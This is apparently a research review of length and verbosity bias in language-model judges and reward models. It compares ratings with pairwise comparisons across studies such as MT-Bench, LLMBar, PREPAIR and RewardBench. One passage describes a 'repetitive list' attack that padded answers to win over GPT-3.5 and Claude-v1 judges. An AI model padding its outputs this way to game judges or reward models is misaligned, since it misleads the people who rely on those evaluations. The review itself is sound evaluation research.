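They then gave the judges an answer that followed all the instructions and one that broke one, two or three of them. This is the best test of whether ratings were robust or just coarse, because a scale too coarse to register a broken instruction would give both answers the same score. The two large judges usually identified the better answer in both ratings and comparisons. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in comparisons, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed accuracy in ratings.

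Rounding can't easily explain that. Assertiveness did not outweigh a broken instruction in the ratings, so if it had added the same amount to the judge's opinion in both formats, it should not have outweighed one in the comparisons either. It seems to have had more influence when the judge saw both answers. Jeong and colleagues also found that comparisons amplify superficial preferences on LLMBar, a test set in which the better answer is known.

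However, Tripathi and colleagues ran this test only for assertiveness, which doesn't have to add words. In their example for one broken instruction, the assertive answer has 53 words, the plain version has 61, and the answer that follows every instruction has 57. The same test with wordier answers would be more relevant to length.

The ratings were less convincing on open-ended questions. When the researchers ranked the MT-Bench chatbots by ratings, GPT-4 was among the lowest, along with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat both in all eight categories of question. The ratings may therefore have flipped so rarely on MT-Bench partly because they were not very sensitive to any difference between answers, including quality.

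### Longer summaries with the same content

An earlier experiment varied both length and format, using summaries instead of chatbot answers. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, studied how well language models summarise ten news articles about the same event. To test GPT-4 as a judge, they had it assess original summaries and longer versions meant to have the same content. In one format GPT-4 graded each summary alone, and in the other it compared the two. It judged faithfulness (whether the summary matches the articles) and coverage (how much of the articles' important information the summary includes) separately.

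The table shows how often each version did better. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the remaining pairs were ties, and the longer-win rate counts each tie as half a win.

| Criterion and format | Original better | Longer version better | Ties | Longer-win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, grades | 41.4% | 20.6% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Faithfulness, comparisons | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 49.9% |
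| Coverage, grades | 53.5% | 16.3% | 30.2% | 31.4% |
| Coverage, comparisons | 1.1% | 0.8% | 98.1% | 49.9% |

GPT-4 marked longer summaries down when it graded them alone, but showed almost no length preference when it compared them. Huang and colleagues conclude that comparisons greatly reduce the bias, which is the opposite of the advice Tripathi and colleagues give. But the format effect, as this report defines it, is positive, at about 10 points for faithfulness and 18 for coverage, because longer summaries did better in comparisons than when graded alone.

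One explanation is that a judge that sees both summaries can tell they contain the same information, while a judge that sees only the longer one reacts to its wordiness. Another is that the longer versions left out some content, but then they should also have lost more of the comparisons.

The ties need some caution because GPT-4 was sensitive to order in this task. When Huang and colleagues swapped the order of summaries from two different systems, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only about 60% of the time, and it tended to favour whichever summary came second. If they counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, some of the ties in the table could be cases where GPT-4's preference changed with the order. Those ties would not show a steady preference for either length, but they could conceal a weak one.

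These results also show that ratings can produce fewer ties than comparisons. Grading produced a winner in 62% to 70% of pairs and comparison in less than 2%, whereas Tripathi and colleagues' judges almost always picked a winner when comparing and rarely did when rating. The prompt, the criterion and the tie rule seem to matter more than whether the judge rates or compares. Neither format was clearly more accurate. GPT-4's comparisons agreed slightly better with human judgements on faithfulness (a rank correlation of 0.27, against 0.21 for Likert grades), and its Likert grades agreed slightly better on coverage (0.37 against 0.32).

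### Repeated lists

Zheng and colleagues tested a cruder way of adding length. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items became one of ten that covered everything twice. They checked whether judges favored the new answer over the old one.

The "repetitive list" attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 21 of 23 cases each (91.3%), and against GPT-4 in 2 of 23 (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the researchers showed them two identical answers, so the failures of GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were not simply due to an inability to declare ties.

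This is unusually clean evidence that a judge can reward length that adds nothing. But it covers only comparisons, because the researchers do not report scores for the two versions. A judge rating the longer version alone might also have caught the repetition, which is noticeable without the original. Because the test used only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

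### When people choose the shorter answer

Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, studied answers that varied naturally in length. They used Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, to generate 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers acknowledge that the longer answers may have been better.

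They therefore tried using human choices as the standard. On pairs of conversations from an Anthropic dataset, they measured how often a model disagreed with the human choice, and defined verbosity bias as

P(disagrees | human chose the shorter) − P(disagrees | human chose the longer).

A positive value means the model disagrees with people more often when they choose the shorter option. The bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

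This measure can also be positive for a judge that ignores length. Suppose the longer conversation is better in 70% of pairs, people pick the better one 75% of the time, and the model always does. People are then wrong in 12.5% of the cases where they choose the longer conversation and 43.75% of the cases where they choose the shorter one. The model disagrees with them in exactly those cases, so its measured bias would be the difference between the two rates, 0.31, which is almost the same as GPT-4's.

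These numbers are invented, but people in the dataset did tend to prefer the longer option, and human choices are noisy. The published values could reflect a real preference for length, human error, or both. The researchers would reply that a model used in place of annotators only has to agree with them, whether or not they are right. Agreement is a reasonable standard for choosing an annotator, but it doesn't measure how much length affects the model's judgments when quality is fixed. Saito and colleagues used only comparisons, so they cannot show whether GPT-4's ratings would have disagreed with people in the same way.

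### Information mass

Hu and colleagues assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its information mass and its desirability. Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of length, and includes correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. They concluded that length raises win rates mainly through information mass.

Besides comparing concise and detailed answers, they had GPT-4 write answers with similar information mass but different desirability. Biased, illogical or toxic answers lost heavily to ordinary ones. They then tried to increase both information mass and desirability with a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, which raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%.

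The detailed answers had both more words and more information mass, and no version added fluent words while keeping desirability and information mass the same. Answers made of three copies of the same text came closest, but Hu and colleagues attribute their losses to poor consistency, which is part of desirability. The results therefore fit a judge that rewards information, but also one that rewards both information and length, as long as the text is not obviously repetitive.

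Hu and colleagues also had people compare the answers. The table's first two columns give win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which average 363 words. For the last two columns, the researchers had GPT-4 write new baseline answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each answer with a baseline in the same range.

| Answers GPT-4 wrote when told to be | People, ordinary baseline | GPT-4, ordinary baseline | People, matched length | GPT-4, matched length |
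|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Against the ordinary baseline, detailed answers had a win rate 51 points higher than concise ones when people judged, and 50 points higher when GPT-4 judged. On these answers, GPT-4 did not favour length more than people did. Hu and colleagues show one case in which GPT-4 chose a very long answer about whether a tweet was offensive while people chose a short one, but that case does not match the averages.

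Matching the lengths roughly halved both differences. The half that disappeared was not necessarily all bias, because matching lengths, like AlpacaEval's length adjustment, also removes the benefit of useful detail.

All of these judgements are comparisons. Having GPT-4 rate the same concise, ordinary and detailed answers one at a time would show whether it still favours information mass as much.

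### Newer judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five more recent models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. He intended the two to be equally good, so a tie was the correct verdict. His bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Halving this score and adding 50% gives the longer answer's win rate, with each tie counted as half a win.

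| Judge | Bias score | Longer-win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score could be as large as 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance. Soumik claims at one point that all five models preferred the shorter answers, which contradicts his figures. In 25 other pairs, one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and every judge, including those that did not favour padding, preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

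Llama 3.3 70B was also one of Tripathi and colleagues' judges. Its strong preference for expanded answers makes it more plausible that length caused some of its flips in pairwise comparisons. Length may also have caused some of its flips in ratings, where prolix rewrites flipped more of its verdicts than either of the other styles did.

Other recent studies also measure the effect of length in only one format. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for chatbots that converse by speech, reports a preference for longer responses of 17.3% among model judges and 12.9% among people. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether models favour their own answers, found that model judges' scores correlated positively with length. Ratings can therefore favour longer answers too, although the correlation could partly reflect better answers.

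*FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge trained to give consistent verdicts across ratings and comparisons, partly in response to Tripathi and colleagues' findings. Such training could shrink the format effect without making the judge less sensitive to length, because a judge can be consistent while favouring longer answers equally in both formats.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used current or reasoning models as judges while varying length and format together. Tripathi and colleagues came closest, but their judge models date from 2024 and their rewrites changed much more than length. Peng and colleagues used 2026 models, but only to give scores.

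Soumik's data might allow a partial test. In one of his conditions, the judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before it named a winner. He used only the named winner, but he has released the individual results. If those include the scores for the 50 expanded answers, an analyst could total each answer's scores and check whether the judge picked the longer answer more often than it gave that answer the higher total. This would compare pairwise choices with ratings made side by side. Testing isolated ratings would require new judgements, with the judge scoring each of the 100 answers separately.

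## Model judges on test sets with a known better answer

When a rewrite flips a judge's verdict, it is unclear which verdict was right unless the test set has a known better answer. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong and colleagues had model judges both rate and compare the same pairs of answers, and counted how often they picked the better one. Comparisons were less accurate than ratings on pairs designed to mislead, but more accurate on ordinary pairs. The researchers conclude that comparing answers amplifies a judge's preference for superficial qualities, including verbosity. For some of the weaker judges, their results support the general claim about superficial qualities, but the study hardly tests the claim about verbosity.

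### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

The misleading pairs come from LLMBar, a test set introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It tests whether judges notice when an answer disregards the prompt. In each of its 319 adversarial pairs, one answer follows the prompt and the other only looks good. The labels seem reliable, since two experts agreed on 57 of 60 pairs. The ordinary pairs come from MT-Bench, where the "better" answer is the one a person voted for.

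The table shows how often each judge was right.

| Judge | LLMBar, ratings | LLMBar, comparisons | MT-Bench, ratings | MT-Bench, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.35% | 36.05% | 51.55% | 60.65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.44% | 48.59% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 61.72% | 67.20% |
| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 54.64% | 67.90% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 52.29% | 69.41% |

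On LLMBar, every judge was more accurate with ratings than with comparisons, but the gap shrinks from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o. The 2-point gap is six pairs out of 319 and could easily be chance. Both formats' prompts told the judge that an answer should not contain more or less than the instruction asks for, so different guidance on length cannot explain the gaps.

The paper gives Llama 3.1's accuracy with comparisons as 61.44% in one table and 48.59% in the main results. The first figure is the same as its accuracy with ratings, which would mean that format made no difference. The second is almost certainly correct, because the average improvement the researchers report for their own method can be reproduced only with that figure.

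On MT-Bench, comparisons score 5 to 17 points higher than ratings, but part of that lead probably comes from ties. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number ratings there, and a judge that gives both answers an 8 cannot agree with a person who picked a winner. On LLMBar they used probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie. When they used weighted scores on a third set of mostly easy pairs, GPT-4o's comparisons led by 4 points instead of 17. MT-Bench votes are also a matter of taste, so if people voted for longer answers because they were longer, a judge with the same preference would count as more accurate.

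### How LLMBar's pairs were selected

Zeng and colleagues had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected them where necessary.

This selection puts comparisons at a disadvantage. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in either format, and its mistakes in one format are unrelated to its mistakes in the other. On the pairs it got wrong when comparing, its comparisons are right 0% of the time and its ratings 70% of the time, although neither format is better overall. GPT-3.5 belongs to the same family as the judges that did the filtering, which helps explain why its comparisons did worse than coin flips. The selection would affect other judges to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the filtering judges when comparing.

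LLMBar also has 100 "natural" pairs, which Zeng and colleagues took from existing datasets and edited until one answer was objectively better. They did not filter these pairs against ChatGPT. In each format, the four OpenAI judges in the table got 361 of 400 verdicts on these pairs right. The equal accuracy fits both the selection explanation and Jeong and colleagues' view that comparisons are at a disadvantage only when the worse answer has misleading surface appeal.

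Two other results suggest that the gap is fragile. Zeng and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4 in both formats on the adversarial pairs, using the same version of the model and nearly the same rules. Weighted by subset size, their figures come to 81.0% for comparisons and 81.3% for ratings, while Jeong and colleagues found a gap of 5 points. The two studies differ mostly in their comparison figures. Zeng and colleagues averaged over both orders of each pair. Jeong and colleagues' percentages all correspond to whole numbers of pairs, which suggests that they used a single order, so position bias may have affected their comparisons.

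Jeong and colleagues also report in their appendix that GPT-3.5 scored 46.08% with ratings and 42.32% with comparisons after GPT-4 reworded the prompts. The gap between the two scores fell from 16 points to 4, with no change to the answers or the format.

### Whether the worse answers are longer

This is relevant to length only if LLMBar's worse answers tend to be longer. Neither paper reports average lengths, but both print examples. The table gives the word counts for seven pairs, the first five from Zeng and colleagues and the last two from Jeong and colleagues.

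| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface area of a cube with side 4 | 1 | 38 |
| Meaning of "smaller fish to fry" | 45 | 48 |
| A sentence about the order of eight numbers | 16 | 19 |
| Make up a nickname | 24 | 6 |
| What happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017 | 5 | 80 |
| A witty headline about spinach | 10 | 11 |
| An example of artificial intelligence | 39 | 55 |

The seven pairs are illustrations, not a random sample. The worse answer is longer in six of them, but in three of those six the difference is only one to three words. The Catalonia pair is a test of verbosity, because the better answer says there was an independence referendum and the worse one is a paragraph about the region that never mentions the vote. In the nickname pair, the better answer is longer because it asks the user for an interesting fact to work with, while the worse one just offers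 "Nickname".

How closely the gap in accuracy is tied to length depends on how often the worse answer is longer. If it is longer in every pair, GPT-3.5 chose the longer answer 64% of the time in comparisons and 48% in ratings, a difference of 16 points. If it is longer in 60% of pairs, and the judge is equally accurate whichever answer is longer, the difference is only about 3 points.

Zeng and colleagues produced the worse answers differently in each of the adversarial set's four parts, so comparing the parts gives another clue. The table shows by how many points ratings beat comparisons for each part.

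| Worse answer (number of pairs) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a similar prompt from the same dataset (134) | +14.9 | +14.9 | +3.7 | +2.2 |
| Answers a similar prompt that GPT-4 wrote (92) | +28.3 | +7.6 | +5.4 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4 made it unhelpful on purpose (47) | −2.1 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues devised the pair by hand (46) | +15.2 | +15.2 | +13.0 | +10.9 |

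Comparisons did no worse than ratings on pairs for which GPT-4 had been told to write an unhelpful answer that looked correct. In both printed examples of that kind, the nickname and the eight numbers, the worse answer is shorter than the better one or barely longer. Comparisons did worse than ratings most consistently on the pairs devised by hand, which include the Catalonia one. In the largest group, a small, weak model wrote many of the better answers, while people or stronger models such as ChatGPT wrote the worse ones, which were probably longer.

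One would expect this pattern if length mattered, but the groups also differ in tone, polish and the kind of mistake. Two of the groups have only 46 and 47 pairs, so a gap of 11 to 15 points is just five to seven pairs. LLMBar is public, so anyone could settle the question by splitting the pairs by which answer is longer. If comparisons amplify a preference for length, they should be less accurate than ratings mainly where the worse answer is longer.

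### An answer with too many examples

Jeong and colleagues' clearest case of a judge rewarding extra material is a pair of answers to a prompt for an example that illustrates the concept of artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and adjusts to the amount of dirt. The worse one lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, drug development, fraud detection and several other uses.

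GPT-3.5 compared the two answers, wrote out its reasoning and then chose the list. It wrote that the list was broader and more comprehensive, and that the vacuum cleaner lacked "depth and variety". When the researchers had it comment on each answer separately before choosing, it wrote that the list went beyond the instruction, which asked for a single example, and it chose the vacuum cleaner.

The first verdict resembles the coverage effect that Marsh suggested for ratings of lecturers. An answer that names only a vacuum cleaner seems thin next to a list of nine applications, but it answers the prompt when read alone. However, the list is only 16 words longer, and GPT-3.5's verdict cited its range as a strength. A fairer test of length would pair the original vacuum cleaner answer with a 55-word version of the same answer.

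The judge's explanations do not settle the question either. In 64 of the 100 wrong choices that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge correctly named a weakness of the answer it chose, but it may have given the flaw little weight. In the spinach example, its criticisms of the headline it wrongly chose were that "Win" might seem slightly exaggerated and that the tone might be too informal for some readers. The researchers also did not report how often the judge chose the longer answer in these 100 cases.

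### Pairs with the same average length

The third set that Jeong and colleagues used is the chat section of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models. The section is drawn from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. One of its subsets, AlpacaEval-Length, has 95 pairs, each with a better answer from Llama 2 Chat 70B and a worse one from Guanaco 13B, a weaker chatbot. Lambert and colleagues chose these two chatbots because their answers have about the same average length, so that a model cannot find the better answer by picking the longer one.

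| Judge | AlpacaEval-Length, ratings | AlpacaEval-Length, comparisons | All 358 chat pairs, ratings | All 358 chat pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.74% | 83.16% | 75.70% | 87.99% |
| GPT-4 | 86.32% | 92.63% | 88.55% | 95.81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.47% | 96.84% | 91.90% | 96.09% |
| GPT-4o | 84.21% | 92.63% | 90.22% | 93.85% |

Comparisons beat ratings for all four judges, by 6 to 8 points on the AlpacaEval-Length pairs, where length is no clue to the better answer. This lead should have disappeared if comparisons did well on ordinary pairs only because the better answer is usually longer and comparisons reward length more.

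This result is not evidence that comparisons resist verbosity. Despite its name, the subset does not pair padded answers with concise ones, and the two answers in a pair can differ greatly in length even though the average lengths are equal. A judge that favoured length would gain accuracy when the better answer was longer and lose it when the better answer was shorter, and the overall accuracy could hide both effects. As with LLMBar, splitting the pairs by which answer is longer would help separate these effects. With 95 pairs and accuracy around 90%, though, the standard error of the difference between the two halves would be about 6 percentage points.

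*RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, would be a better source of pairs. It tests whether reward models prefer a concise better answer to a verbose worse one. Researchers could give those pairs to a prompted judge using both Likert ratings and pairwise comparisons. Adding pairs in which the better answer is the verbose one would show whether the judge favours length or simply makes more mistakes.

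### Reasoning about each answer alone

Jeong and colleagues' own remedy is PREPAIR, short for pointwise reasoning within pairwise evaluation. It has three steps:

1. The judge reads the prompt and the first answer only, and writes a short assessment that points out any serious failure to follow the instruction.
2. It does the same for the second answer, without seeing the first.
3. It then sees both answers along with the two assessments, and picks a winner.

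The judge gives no scores, so PREPAIR is still a comparison. To test whether reading the answers separately matters, the researchers also tried a version in which the judge wrote the same kind of assessments while looking at both answers.

| Judge | LLMBar, plain comparison | LLMBar, assessments written together | LLMBar, PREPAIR | MT-Bench, plain comparison | MT-Bench, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
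| GPT-3.5 | 36.05% | 37.62% | 54.23% | 60.65% | 61.36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.75% | 43.26% | 53.60% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.59% | 61.44% | 70.84% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.03% | 68.65% | 78.06% | 67.20% | 64.10% |
| GPT-4 | 77.74% | 78.37% | 80.88% | 67.90% | 65.34% |
| GPT-4o | 85.89% | 86.21% | 86.21% | 69.41% | 69.50% |

PREPAIR raised accuracy on LLMBar by an average of 11 percentage points. (The paper's figure of 24.48% is the average relative gain.) The four weakest judges were 9 to 17 points more accurate when they wrote the assessments separately than when they wrote them together. This is the paper's best evidence that seeing both answers is part of the problem, because both methods asked for the same kind of explanation. GPT-4o was equally accurate with either method.

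Seeing both answers may be only part of the problem. In another test, GPT-3.5 first wrote down what a good answer to the prompt should do, then compared the two answers side by side. Its accuracy was 53.92%, almost the same as with PREPAIR, and rose to 58.31% when the two methods were combined. Writing the criteria first perhaps makes a judge less likely to prefer an answer with nine examples when the user wants one.

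On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points each and made little difference to the other two models. The researchers' claim that it does not compromise ordinary evaluation is therefore slightly too strong. PREPAIR also takes three model calls per pair instead of one, although a developer can reuse the assessments of individual answers. Comparing ten answers with one another takes 45 comparisons, and PREPAIR adds only ten assessments.

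Jeong and colleagues say that PREPAIR reduces the preference for verbose answers, but they did not test this directly. They did not run PREPAIR on the AlpacaEval-Length pairs or break down its LLMBar results by length. The artificial intelligence example is suggestive, but it is only one example.

### Newer judges and harder pairs

GPT-4o, from 2024, is the newest judge in these experiments, and format mattered least for it on LLMBar. Current models may show no gap between formats on those pairs. They could still show one on harder pairs, since even GPT-4o-mini's comparisons were 96% accurate on the RewardBench chat pairs, which leaves little room for a bias to lower accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers a harder benchmark with new prompts from people, on which reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

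*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a more recent study of both formats, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model's average ratings for the two sets of answers were close, differing by 0.19 and 0.36 points respectively on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. When they had to choose, both models still picked winners, but their choices were often unstable even where the ratings were almost equal. This fits Jeong and colleagues' worry that a forced choice exaggerates small differences. The unstable choices would be evidence of a preference for length only if they favoured the longer answer, and the reported gaps and instability don't show whether they did.

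## Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons

Training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number and train a reward model to predict the rest. If judges favour longer answers more in one format than in the other, a reward model trained on that format may pass the preference on to the chatbot. Even if judges treat length the same way in both formats, the training objectives for the two formats can respond to it differently.

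Even a reward model trained on comparisons scores one answer at a time, so showing judges both answers can affect the model only through the labels they give.

### The two loss functions

A regression reward model predicts the rating itself. If r(x, y) is the model's score for answer y to prompt x, and s is the rating the answer received, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)².

If the model predicts 2.2 for an answer with a rating of 3, the loss is 0.64. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. In a variant, Bansal and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and pass the model's output through a sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range.

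A Bradley-Terry reward model takes its name from two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. If the judge preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The σ term is the model's estimate of the probability that y₁ wins. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer's score is one point higher, and 1.31 when it is one point lower. A tie has no preferred answer, so Bansal and colleagues dropped ties from the training data.

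Squared error grows when a prediction overshoots the rating, but the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other answer's, so it doesn't hold scores to a fixed scale. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained at NVIDIA, which finished with Bradley-Terry training, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on one benchmark, although the original ratings ran from 0 to 4. The two kinds of model therefore can't be compared by how many points of reward they add per hundred words, but they can be compared by how often they score the longer of two equally good answers higher.

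### How length enters each loss

Suppose a reward model's score has three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b × length(y) + c(x, y).

The first part depends only on the prompt, the second on the answer's length, and the third on everything else about the answer. In the Bradley-Terry loss, a(x) appears in both scores and cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = b × (length(y₁) − length(y₂)) + c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂).

Differences in length affect b only when they are between answers to the same prompt. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a question about boiling an egg, but that difference has no effect on b.

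If the model could detect only length, b would be positive whenever the preferred answers were longer on average than the rejected ones. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the answers GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred were 1.2 words shorter on average, so a length-only model would learn a slight preference for shorter answers. A real reward model detects much more than length, but b can still reflect any quality the model fails to detect. For example, if longer answers are more often correct and the model can't check facts, it will use length as a proxy for correctness.

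A regression pools the answers to all prompts. If it uses length alone, its slope is the covariance of length and rating divided by the variance of length. Each of these splits into a part within prompts and a part between prompts, which gives

b = w × (within-prompt slope) + (1 − w) × (between-prompt slope).

The within-prompt slope is how much ratings rise with length among answers to the same prompt. The between-prompt slope is how much a prompt's average rating rises with the average length of its answers. The weight w is the share of the variance in answer length that lies within prompts.

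Suppose w is 0.25, and ratings rise by 0.1 points per hundred words within prompts and by 0.4 points between prompts. The pooled slope is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.325 points per hundred words. If this model were then used to choose among several answers to one prompt, it would weight length more than three times as heavily as the raters did.

The error can also go the other way. If prompts that need long answers are hard and chatbots answer them badly, the between-prompt slope might be −0.2. The pooled slope would then be −0.125, and the model would penalise length even though raters slightly favoured it.

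An actual reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it may learn to remove this error. If it could predict each prompt's average rating perfectly, those predictions would account for the differences between prompts, and the slope for length would be 0.1. But it has to estimate those averages from other prompts, so some of the between-prompt slope may remain. Researchers would have to measure how much, and they cannot tell from the formula alone which kind of model will favour length more.

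### Training on both formats with the same answers

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the chatbot Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using judgements of the same answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The last column shows results for its Chat-Hard category, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs.

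| Training data and loss | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes, squared error | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings only, squared error | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
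| The same model after extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 |

The margin and scaled losses use the strength of each preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss subtracts m from the gap between the two scores, so the loss becomes small only when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is like showing the model the pair m times.

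Suppose annotators rated one answer much better than another, and the model scores the better answer one point higher. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the better answer three points lower, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss is therefore smaller than the margin loss when the model has the right order and larger when the model is badly wrong.

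Scaling the loss could also change how a reward model treats length. Annotators were told to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers and to mark that preference as slight. The scaled loss gives slight preferences a third of the weight of strong ones, so a model trained with it may learn less of this rule than one trained with the regular loss, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

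The researchers made the final model by extrapolation, moving the weights further in the direction they had changed between the ratings stage and the comparisons stage.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well, as long as the loss uses the strength of each preference. The scores support this, since 93.0 and 92.7 are too close to rank. When the researchers retrained their 93.7 model without 42 prompts (less than half a percent of the data) that overlapped with the benchmark, it scored 93.3. They also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.

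In another run, which separates the effect of the labels from that of the loss, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and used these instead of the real comparisons in the second stage of training. The model scored 92.9, no better than the ratings model it started from, whereas the real comparisons had raised the score to 93.7. The comparisons seem to contain information that the ratings lack, which could be about length or anything else annotators notice when they have to choose.

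RewardBench accuracy does not measure length sensitivity. Suppose the longer answer is better in 100 pairs and the shorter answer is better in another 100. One reward model is right in 93 pairs of each group. A second is right in 99 of the pairs where the longer answer is better and 87 of the pairs where the shorter answer is better. Both are 93% accurate, but the first model scores the longer answer higher in 100 of the 200 pairs, and the second does so in 112.

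The Chat-Hard scores are slightly more relevant to length, because LLMBar's worse answers have surface appeal, which may include length. The model trained with the regular Bradley-Terry loss scored 3.9 points lower on Chat-Hard than the model trained on helpfulness ratings, as one would expect if comparisons taught the model to reward surface appeal. But 3.9 points is only about 18 pairs, and the scaled loss removed most of the gap without changing the label format.

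### Answer length after training

Wang and colleagues then trained chatbots with three methods and reported the average length of the chatbots' answers to MT-Bench questions. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot learns from pairs of answers using its own Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model. In PPO and REINFORCE, two forms of reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

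| Method | Source of the training signal | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chatbot | – | 1,728.6 |
| DPO, regular | Comparisons | 1,502.2 |
| DPO, margin | Comparisons | 1,496.6 |
| DPO, scaled | Comparisons | 1,514.8 |
| DPO, regular | Ratings converted to preferences | 1,609.2 |
| PPO | Reward model trained on both formats | 1,842.8 |
| PPO | Regression reward model | 1,506.2 |
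| REINFORCE | Reward model trained on both formats | 2,199.8 |

REINFORCE produced the longest answers, 27% above the starting length. This result cannot show which format favours length, because the reward model was trained on both, ratings first and then comparisons. PPO used the same reward model but lengthened answers by only 7%, so the training method alone made a large difference. The researchers found that REINFORCE was much better at raising the reward.

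Some of the added length was useful. The starting chatbot and the DPO and PPO versions answered "two" when asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The REINFORCE version listed the letters one by one and correctly answered "three". Its win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval also rose from 38.1% to 57.6%, so GPT-4-Turbo preferred its answers for more than their length.

Two of the runs allow a comparison between formats, and their results point in opposite directions. With regular DPO, ratings converted to preferences produced answers 7% longer than real comparisons did. The training setup was otherwise the same, so this is the paper's cleanest evidence on format and output length. However, the rule in favour of shorter answers applied only to the comparisons, and that rule alone could have made the comparison-trained chatbot more concise. The gap of 107 characters is also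 an average over just 160 answers, with no margin of error given.

PPO with the reward model trained on both formats produced answers 22% longer than PPO with the regression reward model. This gap is larger but harder to interpret, because the regression model was older, started from a different version of Llama, scored only 88.8 on RewardBench and guided one round of PPO instead of two. NVIDIA's regression models of this type can also predict verbosity as a separate attribute and combine the attributes in a weighted sum. A negative weight on verbosity would penalize it directly, which no Bradley-Terry model in the paper does.

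### Choosing the best of 64 answers

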